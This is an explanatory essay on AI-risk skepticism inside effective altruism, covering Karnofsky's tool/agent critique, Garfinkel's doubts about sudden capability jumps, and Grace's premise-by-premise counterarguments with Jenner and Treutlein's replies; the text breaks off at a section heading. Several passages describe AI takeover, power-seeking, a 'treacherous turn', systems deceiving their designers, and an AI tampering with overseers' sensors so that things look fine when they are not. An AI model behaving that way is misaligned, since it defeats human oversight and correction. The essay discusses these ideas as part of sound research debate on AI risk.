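# AI risk skeptics inside effective altruism and how their critiques were received

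## The case for AI existential risk and who counts as an internal skeptic

Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its central organisations, defines it as a philosophy that encourages people "to find the most effective ways to help others". Shultz (2026) quotes this definition in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* before attacking the movement. Effective altruism goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the original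 idea as treating charity like a math problem, with the aim of finding which causes save the most lives per dollar.

Much of the movement's attention later moved to AI, particularly the possibility that very capable AI systems could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Effective altruists did a great deal to turn that worry into a funded field of research, and they also wrote some of the most detailed objections to it. It is hard to tell whether those objections changed anyone's mind, partly because people on both sides have used the same words and numbers to mean different things.

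The turn to AI owed a lot to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority (in strong versions, the overriding one). If humanity could last for thousands more centuries, an event that cut its history short would prevent all of those future lives as well as end the present ones. Longtermists therefore look for threats that could do permanent damage, and AI soon topped their list. In 2017 the movement's career-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, put the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1% and 10% over 100 years, according to a comment under Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. By 2020 it listed AI first among seven recommended problems, ahead of biological threats, nuclear weapons and climate change.

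The case for AI existential risk doesn't strictly depend on longtermism, so an objection to longtermism does not by itself answer it. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe this century would alarm most people who care only about their own grandchildren.

This priority attracted money and people. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It supports the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By September 2026, the movement was prominent enough that Trump administration officials were attacking it by name, as Nolan and Forlini report.

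### The basic case

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, set out the standard argument in order to list the holes in it, and her objections to each premise became one of the best-known internal critiques. The outline in Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, has three steps, which in simplified form are:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed.
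2. Their goals will probably be bad for humans.
3. They will be able to overpower humans.

"Goal-directed" means tending to bring about some outcome. The word covers everything from a thermostat to a machine that consistently maximizes one quantity, and much of the later argument is about how far along that range a system must be to be dangerous. Grace lists several reasons people give for expecting goal-directed systems. Such systems are useful, so companies will want them. Training may produce them even when nobody intends it. People also cite "coherence arguments", roughly that a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards and so faces some pressure to become more consistent over time.

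The second step rests on how developers make AI systems. They train a modern system rather than writing its goals directly, so it may end up misaligned, with goals or behavior they did not intend. Information about human values is not enough to prevent this. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord pointed out that language models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining challenge is "making them care".

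An AI system with misaligned goals need not be hostile to humans. Many researchers expect systems with quite different goals to seek power, because resources and influence help with almost any goal. For the third step, Ord has compared humans with other animals. Humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because of their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work together. An AI system with more of those abilities could take that control away. Many versions of the case add an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, leaving little time to correct mistakes.

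The steps depend on one another, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each of the three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 51%. At 50% each the answer is 12.5%. Neither person thinks any step absurd, and they differ by a factor of four. (Carlsmith made a much more careful calculation of this type in 2021, and some of its reviewers came out far lower.)

The basic case also leaves out some routes to disaster. Ord's book *The Precipice* mentions that people might gradually hand over power to AI systems, or deliberately misuse very powerful ones. A person could reject all three steps above and still worry about these possibilities.

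### One person, several probabilities

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but the term also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a civilization that collapses and never recovers or one that permanently loses control to AI systems. "P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People use the term loosely, and it means little unless they specify which outcome they mean, by what date and under what conditions.

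Paul Christiano's numbers show how much this matters. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2023, tired of the ambiguity, Christiano published separate guesses for separate questions:

| Outcome | Christiano's guess, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| The same, if nobody makes any effort to prevent it | about 50% |
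| Any AI takeover, including by later systems that AI builds | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

A journalist could accurately report Christiano's probability of AI doom as 11%, 22% or 46%. The 46% figure includes risks that many people would not call AI risk, such as unwise political commitments made during a period of very fast change. Christiano warned readers to treat these figures as having half a significant digit, because his answer might be 33% one day and 66% another.

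Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. In November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that Christiano meant a world in which AI systems are in charge and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano described "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. The 10% covers twelve months, whereas the earlier 22% had no calendar deadline, so reading the two as a trend would suggest that Christiano's concern had fallen when it had risen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*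 (Constantin, 2026) adds that Christiano, by then on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was speaking as a private citizen.

### Ord's table

The usual historical reference point is a table in *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020. In it Ord gave personal estimates of the chance that various threats would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The main entries are these:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
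|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All risks together | about 1 in 6 |

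AI alone makes up more than half of Ord's total risk estimate, and Ord rated it a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord's estimate for AI combined two guesses, which Ord explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord saw about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. The total assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce these risks, and Ord thought it would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual.

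Ord warned readers not to take his numbers as precise or completely objective, and wrote that each could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range from about 3% to 30%. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), admired the book but found even this margin surprisingly narrow, and suspected that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude might still be appropriate. MichaelA also could not tell whether "unaligned AI" meant only systems that pursue goals their operators never wanted, or also included obedient systems used by a malicious operator and well-meaning systems that make a catastrophic mistake. A critic who puts the risk from the first kind of system at 2% may disagree with Ord by a lot or by rather little, depending on which meaning Ord intended.

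By February 2024, Ord saw many changes in AI but did not think they had clearly raised or lowered the overall risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he declined to give new figures, saying that the old ones were heavily rounded and none had changed much. Changes in other people's estimates since 2020 are harder to summarize.

### Three kinds of skepticism

The topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines AI risk skepticism as skepticism about *arguments* that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk (EA Forum, 2020). This definition covers at least three positions, which call for different replies.

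Some skeptics think the risk is low. They find one or more steps in the basic case weak and arrive at a probability well below Ord's, though seldom zero. In one forum exchange, a reader suggested a rule of thumb of about 10% for people convinced by the classic arguments and about 1% for people who reject specific arguments but still expect AI to become very powerful. To change these skeptics' minds, a defender has to repair the weak step or offer a different route to catastrophe.

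Others accept that the risk is real but object to very high estimates, and they may still be quite alarmed. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 estimates, which included a 22% chance of AI takeover, put the chance of disaster above 95% without effective intervention. Christiano replied that the chance of takeover was nearer 50% with no policy effort at all, and he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. He was the skeptic in that exchange, though most of the public would have found his 22% estimate shocking. The dispute here is over what could justify near-certainty, and more evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't settle it.

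A third group doubts that anyone can produce an estimate reliable enough to act on. Forecasters normally earn trust through a record of predictions that other people can check, and there is no record of existential catastrophes to check against. One reader of MichaelA's post made roughly this point about Ord's table, arguing that too few of the events are near enough or likely enough to test his probabilities. Someone who holds this view isn't offering a low estimate of their own. Citing the median expert estimate of 5% doesn't answer their objection, because they doubt that figure as much as Ord's 10%.

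Ord argued that even a 1-in-1,000 risk would deserve serious global attention, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% may want many of the same policies. They are more likely to disagree about whether AI risk should get money that could otherwise buy malaria nets, or about drastic measures such as halting AI development, because those decisions depend heavily on how large the risk is.

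### Who counts as internal

An internal skeptic is someone who argued that effective altruism overstated its case for AI risk, or its estimates of that risk, while working in the movement, receiving its funding or regularly taking part in it. Many critics meet only half of this definition. The Trump officials who mock AI "doom" are outsiders. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticizes the movement for being too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, but wants more resistance to AI rather than less worry about it.

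It is less clear whether an employee of a movement organisation who doubts a single premise counts as an internal skeptic. The test is whether the doubt lowers their estimate of the risk. Ord, for example, has publicly questioned important parts of the traditional argument. In the 2024 talk, Ord noted that language models are not inherently agents, so the classical threat scenario does not directly apply to them. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that AI systems improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. But Ord left the 1 in 10 estimate roughly where it was in 2024 and called for a moratorium on superintelligence in the 2026 interview, so Ord remains a proponent who has revised the argument. An employee who raised the same doubts and concluded that colleagues' estimates were several times too high would count as a skeptic, even while continuing to work in AI safety.

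An academic funded by the movement also counts as an internal skeptic, even one who never attends its conferences, because the funding gives them a reason to keep quiet. Critics stop being internal once they neither receive movement money nor participate, so papers a philosopher wrote in a funded post are internal criticism, but later ones may not be. A forecaster paid once to review a report technically meets the definition but is closer to an outsider.

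Anonymous writers on the EA Forum are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders because nobody can check where they work. A long posting history is decent evidence that a writer participates regularly, but a single post is almost none. The argument in that post may still be excellent, but it can't show what insiders believed or what happened to insiders who voiced the same view.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is best described as an associate. He has argued about AI with people in and around effective altruism for many years, and the EA Forum's short reading list on AI risk skepticism includes a 2019 interview with him. But his career never depended on the movement. His case can therefore help show whether the movement listened to skeptical arguments, but it provides very little evidence about whether it punished the people who made them.

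When a former member has become an opponent, the objections they raised while still a member count as internal, but later ones do not. Excluding such people altogether would make it impossible to identify critics whom the movement had pushed out. Their later accounts of why they left are relevant testimony, though people who leave on bad terms and people who stay on good terms both have reasons to remember events selectively.

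## Two early critics, Holden Karnofsky and Ben Garfinkel

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. That year he met people who told him about the dangers of advanced AI, and especially about the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2010 GiveWell post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. But he didn't think the institute was a good place to donate.

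GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky answered at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He began with the institute's own scenario, in which someone builds an AI vastly more intelligent than people and too powerful for anyone to stop. The AI maximizes a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. In this scenario, almost any formula would lead the AI to wipe people out, so researchers must work out a "Friendly" one in advance.

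Karnofsky thought this plan was itself dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute designed such an AI and turned it on, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He also thought the institute was assuming a "discrete jump" from specialized programs to an all-round superhuman system. If specialized programs kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness from 2012 would be useless. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

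The 90% chance of catastrophe applies only if someone launches an all-powerful agent, and the other 90% is about the usefulness of a theory, so neither is a p(doom). Karnofsky doubted the institute's forecast and its remedy much more than the danger. He wrote that he would find its case strong if the only objections were the more familiar ones, such as that superhuman AI might be far off or might bargain with humans rather than attack them.

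### Tools and agents

His best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Tools and agents can both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

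Most software calculates what to do in one step and does it in another, so a programmer can leave out the second step. Karnofsky expected superhuman AI to work this way by default. Such a tool could still make mistakes, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, because it would not be trying to achieve anything. People could also use it to study and experiment with ways to build a safe agent.

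Some of the institute's supporters had told him that people would build agents regardless, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer that reckless was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the right precaution was security to stop such people. This is quite a strong criticism of the institute's research, but it isn't a reason to worry less about AI, since a reckless programmer could still build an agent.

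Yudkowsky replied within months in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His main complaint was that "just make suggestions" sounds simple in English but isn't. A real planner can't examine every possible action, so its advice depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. The user may also be unable to check the advice. If the system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, a human can't verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could require understandable explanations, but the system would then choose what to tell people based on how it would affect them, which brings back much of the original problem.

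Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Few prominent AI researchers had proposed tools as the obvious answer, so he did not think the institute had been negligent for not discussing them. He added that specialists would be needed to judge which design was safer.

Karnofsky replied in the comments by proposing that people have the program print its plan, question it about the consequences, adjust the program until the plan looks safe, and only then carry out the plan by other means. Yudkowsky objected that the mathematical model of an ideal AI in Karnofsky's example could pursue only goals about its own sensory input, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, even with unlimited computing power.

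The exchange established that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. Yudkowsky needed the second claim to refute Karnofsky's comparison, and he allowed that a pure planner might turn out to be the best approach. Karnofsky's forecast of what AI would look like by default is easier to judge. In April 2023 the forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked who had been right, and commenters disagreed. One thought AI was plainly heading toward agents. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since language models were far more general than the tool camp expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". AI companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so Karnofsky's forecast has not held up, although this is little evidence about whether tools would have been safer.

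### Doubts about the organization

Much of the 2012 critique concerned the institute itself rather than how AI works. Karnofsky complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, avoided tests of its competence, and believed without good evidence that its staff and supporters were unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too.

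Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and agreed that these complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. He put the tool question in the second group. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favor.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Four years later, Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. He explained his reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

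Karnofsky's biggest change was in how he interpreted the experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that an important topic would have real experts, and that if they weren't endorsing MIRI, they must have strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. The tool/agent distinction was his best guess at those counterarguments. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the topic or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason to dismiss it.

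In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made arguments much like MIRI's but more carefully. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read didn't persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he had made. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risk than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

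Karnofsky also had technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for good results, and he came to think that this might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning also produces systems whose workings are very hard to inspect, whereas his tool was supposed to show its reasoning. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

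Karnofsky also had less specific reasons for changing his mind. MIRI had become better run, and he had grown more open to speculative projects and more impressed by effective altruists. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and thought his changing social circle was a real but relatively minor factor. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of AI safety research grants, and by 2016 Karnofsky was calling the cause an outstanding opportunity. His change of mind mattered a lot because the organization deliberately gave a few people great influence over its grants.

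Karnofsky's objections were only partly answered. Developments in machine learning did more than Yudkowsky did to answer his objection about tools, and MIRI addressed some of his complaints about its management. The account doesn't mention the discrete jump. It also doesn't retract his warning about launching a supposedly Friendly superintelligence, but no retraction was needed, because that warning had always been a reason for concern.

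The discovery that the experts had not really considered the question influenced Karnofsky most. That removes a reason to think the worry is mistaken, but it isn't evidence that the worry is correct. Karnofsky seems to have known this, since he called his reasons "far from conclusive" and did not think people were unreasonable to keep his old view.

### Garfinkel and the sudden jump

Ben Garfinkel addressed the neglected jump in a 2018 talk in London at EA Global, the movement's main conference series. He had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism before joining Bostrom's group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so he was a critic from well inside the movement. At the time of the talk, AI accounted for only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants, but a growing number of people were changing careers to work on it.

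Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, began by separating importance from leverage. AI may well transform the world, but so did steam power, and an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialization to turn out well for people today could have done very little about it. To justify putting AI first, longtermists need a way to affect the outcome that will last. One candidate was preventing a catastrophic accident, and here he examined the older argument found mainly in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Put together from the talk and a later interview, it goes roughly like this:

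1. A single AI system makes a massive jump in ability and soon far exceeds every human and every other system.
2. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal (the "orthogonality thesis").
3. Most goals give a system reason to seek power ("instrumental convergence").
4. Human values are very hard to specify, so the system's goal will be at least slightly wrong, and nobody will be able to stop it from pursuing that goal.

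Garfinkel thought the jump in step 1 lacked support, and he pointed his audience to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano for the detailed arguments. He also found it odd that in these stories the system becomes highly intelligent before somebody gives it a goal, as when a factory owner tells a superintelligence to maximize paperclips. In machine learning, developers usually supply the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes more capable under that guidance. They had already trained programs to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognizing faces and flying helicopters, so it wasn't clear why training should fail for human preferences in particular. Karnofsky had similarly suggested in 2012 that being "Friendly" might turn out to be part of what programmers mean by a system working well.

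Garfinkel later developed these arguments over more than two and a half hours on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he attacked the inference from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the system we build will probably be dangerous". Most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open, but airplanes fly with their windows shut because their builders don't choose designs at random. Similarly, the danger from AI depends on whether the process that produces AI systems tends to select benign ones. The airplane example shows that counting possible goals can't settle this question, but it doesn't show that the process favors benign systems.

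Gradual development matters because the argument relied on a sudden jump in ability to explain why developers would get no warning, why they would have only one attempt to get the AI's goal right, and why no other system could hold the first one in check. If ability instead grows year by year, the first AI that can do everything a person can do will arrive in a world already full of very capable systems. Weaker systems will have misbehaved in ways that did not destroy the world, including, Garfinkel expected, by deceiving their designers. Institutions will also have time to react. He admitted that they may react badly, and gave climate change as an example, but he thought it much better to see a problem coming than to discover it suddenly.

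This part of Garfinkel's case depends on how good the warnings are. A system might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Garfinkel's answer relies on people catching systems that deceive badly before there are systems that deceive well. Gradual progress makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Little scrutiny, and an argument that moved

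Garfinkel's broader complaint was that hardly anyone had tested these arguments in writing. The literature on catastrophic accidents still consisted mostly of one book and one man's essays, largely written before the deep learning boom, and it relied on vague concepts such as "optimization power". Many AI researchers found summaries of it implausible but seldom explained what was wrong with it. Karnofsky had concluded from much the same lack of written criticism that there was no strong counterargument to find. Garfinkel's inference that the arguments had not yet been properly tested seems safer.

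Garfinkel did not want people to abandon the field. He thought AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders" above most areas, partly because probably fewer than 100 people worked on them with the very long term in mind. He gave no probability of catastrophe in the talk. He later wrote on the EA Forum, as bgarfinkel, that he started from a low prior on such risks and needed arguments to raise it, whereas some people who worried about them seemed to start near 50%.

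Defenders of the case can reply that it doesn't need a jump. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky in 2012 that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what we like, and that this could go badly at any speed. Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like", which is on the interview's reading list, describes a failure without a jump, in which people slowly hand the world over to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people really want.

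It doesn't rescue the older argument, though. Anyone who drops the assumption of a sudden jump must explain why people would fail to correct systems whose faults they had years to observe. Competition between companies or countries, or skillful deception, might explain this, but each needs its own evidence. Garfinkel also noted that the more gradual the scenario, the less clear it is that misaligned goals are central to it. People could lose influence over their lives even if every AI system did roughly what its user intended, and technical research on alignment would not prevent that.

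Garfinkel already knew about the newer arguments in 2020 and had some sympathy for them. His trouble, as he told Lempel and colleagues, was that many amounted to a couple of blog posts from the past year, and he would not feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars and large numbers of career changes on that basis. The reply therefore meets his objection to the jump but not his objection to the lack of scrutiny. (Garfinkel later reviewed Joe Carlsmith's much longer version of the case.)

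In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel had warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in AI while its reasons for that interest change. He called it a possible "check engine light" for motivated reasoning. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he answered readers' questions after the interview, he was fairly confident that belief in sudden jumps and very short timelines had fallen over the previous three years, though he allowed that his own experience might be unrepresentative. He doubted that new evidence could fully explain the shift. Changing reasons can also mean that people listened to criticism and dropped a bad argument. Knowing whether their confidence in catastrophe fell when they dropped it would help distinguish this from motivated reasoning.

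## Katja Grace's objections to each premise

Garfinkel had complained that hardly anyone was testing the standard argument in writing. In August 2022, Grace went through it premise by premise. She had assembled her version largely from conversations with people who worried about AI, and she listed the gaps she saw before reading other people's attempts to fill them. She warned that some gaps might have good answers she hadn't come across. She also described what the world might look like if each gap mattered, so readers can now compare some of her doubts with real AI systems.

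Jenner and Treutlein (2022) published the fullest reply that October, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, which went through her list point by point. They argued that if AI development continues without big advances in alignment, an existential catastrophe will probably follow eventually. They set aside how hard those advances would be and when the catastrophe might come. A reader who expects researchers to make the advances in time could therefore accept everything they wrote and still put the overall risk at 5%.

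### Would AI systems be goal-directed enough?

Grace began by complaining that people use "goal-directed" for several different things. In the strictest sense, a goal-directed agent consistently maximizes a utility function, and this is the sense in which most goals, even harmless-sounding ones, give an agent a reason to seek power. Suppose one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could settle for red cubes, but they would still conflict if both projects needed the same limited supply of energy.

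Grace argued that no physical system is really a utility maximizer, because the calculations are far too large. She called systems that push toward a goal without being utility maximizers "pseudo-agents", and she included humans among them. They range roughly from a thermostat to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Near the thermostat end, she imagined a robot made of a huge number of reflexes such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy houses, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

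The argument for AI risk depends on highly agentic systems, and Grace doubted that commercial pressure would produce them. Companies want a system that can take an objective and work out the rest. But she argued that if a strong maximizer with a slightly wrong goal would cause a disaster, a weaker one should cause smaller disasters, which customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. She expected the market to produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on other people, but saw no reason to expect an extreme amount.

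Coherence arguments point more directly toward maximization. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had defended them against critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah. In 2022 she questioned how strong the pressure toward consistency is and where it leads. Her example was a system with these preferences over fruit:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

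The preferences run in a circle, so a trader could charge the system a little for each swap it likes and end up handing back the fruit it started with. The system notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. It tries to fix the problem by rating them equal:

apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

The circle is still there. Grace called the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones, which is slightly too strong, since the trader can now charge for only two swaps per lap instead of three. Two more repairs of the same kind would in fact make the system perfectly consistent. By then, though, it would rate all four fruits equally and wouldn't care which it got. Defenders of coherence arguments can fairly say that a system which keeps repairing itself until it finds nothing wrong will look consistent, at least to itself. That doesn't tell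 us it will want anything ambitious. (Grace suspected that failed repairs like this one are rarer than successful ones.)

She also pointed out that nobody had measured how quickly coherence pressure would change a particular system, or how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. Without a rough idea of both, you can't say whether to expect a disaster within any particular period just because the pressure exists.

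Jenner and Treutlein replied with an argument that doesn't rely on utility maximization. They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, and they focused on how difficult the objective is. A system of reflexes might drive a car across town safely. But people will also want AI to do things that humanity currently can't, such as preventing every disease, and a system that reliably does those things must find new methods. They argued that most of these methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes easy objectives harder. An AI that places election ads well enough to win may be harmless, but once the other party has one too, each side needs a stronger system.

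In other words, people's requests may push AI along the spectrum even if nothing inside the systems does. This is a good answer to the tidying robot example. It explains less well why the new routes would be dangerous, because a new cure might take a lot of laboratory work and no manipulation. The claim about what most routes contain is an intuition, which formal work on power-seeking has tried to turn into a proof. Jenner and Treutlein considered one important objective, preventing anyone else from building a destructive AI. They expected the available plans for it to be catastrophic by default, but acknowledged that this rested on "fuzzy intuitions".

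Grace was mostly describing what a typical system might be like. If many groups build advanced AI, one of them may build an extreme maximizer even if the rest don't. Her doubts about the typical system would then be reassuring only if the other systems, or people using them, could contain it.

Some evidence now bears on whether more capable systems become more coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of AI models into bias and variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a biased error, whereas one that gives a different wrong answer each time has a variable one. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

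incoherence = variance ÷ (bias + variance)

Across the tasks and leading models measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger and more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results support Grace's doubt that greater capability brings greater consistency. They are only indirect evidence about coherence arguments, which concern a system's preferences and what it does when it notices that they conflict. The measure is also a share of the errors, not a count, so a model could fail less often, and pursue its objective quite steadily when it succeeds, while its remaining failures look more random.

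### Would their goals be bad enough?

Grace answered the claim that even slightly wrong goals would be terrible by arguing that humans' values also differ from one another's, probably even after long reflection. If an AI system's values fell within the human range, letting it shape the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other human do so. People can also live with a wider range of values, because incentives keep those who hold them in line, as they do with most unusually nasty humans. She thought this wider range was probably smaller for very capable AI, but still of some size. The case for AI risk therefore has to show that nobody can align AI closely enough, not just that nobody can align it perfectly, and nobody knows how close is enough.

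Grace thought training might get AI quite close to human values. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is "fragile", because leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future that endlessly repeats one pleasant moment. Grace compared this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an AI system trained on many photographs almost never does. She showed eight unselected machine-made faces, all of which had the usual features. She thought someone might leave out boredom when writing down human values from memory, but developers don't train AI that way.

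Jenner and Treutlein agreed that some small errors are harmless, and the mathematics is short. Let U be the true value of each outcome and U′ the imperfect version that the AI maximizes, and suppose U′ is never wrong by more than a small amount ε. If a is the best outcome according to U, and b is the one the AI chooses, then

U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI chose b as the best outcome by its own measure. Its choice therefore falls short of the true best by at most 2ε, so a small error does only a little damage.

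They worried about a different kind of error, where U′ is right in ordinary cases but badly wrong in a few strange ones. In their main example, an AI system tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Training that rewards whatever people approve of could give this a high score. Such errors matter even if they are rare. Suppose an AI scores a million possible plans, all correctly except for one disastrous plan that it rates above the others. Its average error may be tiny, and if it picked a plan at random, the plan would almost certainly be fine. But if it searches all million for the highest score, it will choose the disaster every time.

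They thought the comparison with faces failed for a similar reason. An AI system can make an ordinary face by imitating examples, but nobody has examples of superhuman achievements for it to imitate. Developers might instead have one AI system search for whatever another AI system scores most highly. When people do this with faces, the image the judging system scores highest doesn't look like a face.

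Some readers answered that nobody makes pictures of faces this way, and that people don't choose a partner by searching for whatever most strongly triggers their idea of a good relationship. Future AI needn't choose plans that way either. A harder problem is that almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a face, while even experts may be unable to tell whether a complicated plan will turn out well. Developers who can spot and correct a bad face may therefore still reward a bad plan because it looks good.

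Grace is right that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and modern training has weakened the argument from fragile values. But her example of AI-generated faces mainly shows that AI can learn what people mean by something. Making a system care about what it has learned is a further problem, as Ord said of morality. Grace also didn't argue that training was unlikely to accidentally produce a system set on a treacherous turn, whose real values could be almost anything. Her optimism about small differences between AI and human values applies only if that doesn't happen.

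Grace argued that even a system with bad goals might not care about the distant future. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess, for example, has no reason to spend that time making money to invest in better chess-playing. Humans often plan years ahead but seldom a hundred, so Grace thought developers might have little reason to train AI with very long-term goals, and it wasn't clear to her that such goals would emerge by themselves. Jenner and Treutlein answered that people do have some goals that stretch over a century. More importantly, they thought a capable enough system could take over the world in under a year, so goals a few years long would be dangerous enough. Their reply depends on how quickly an AI system could take over, which Grace disputed next.

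### Could they overpower humanity?

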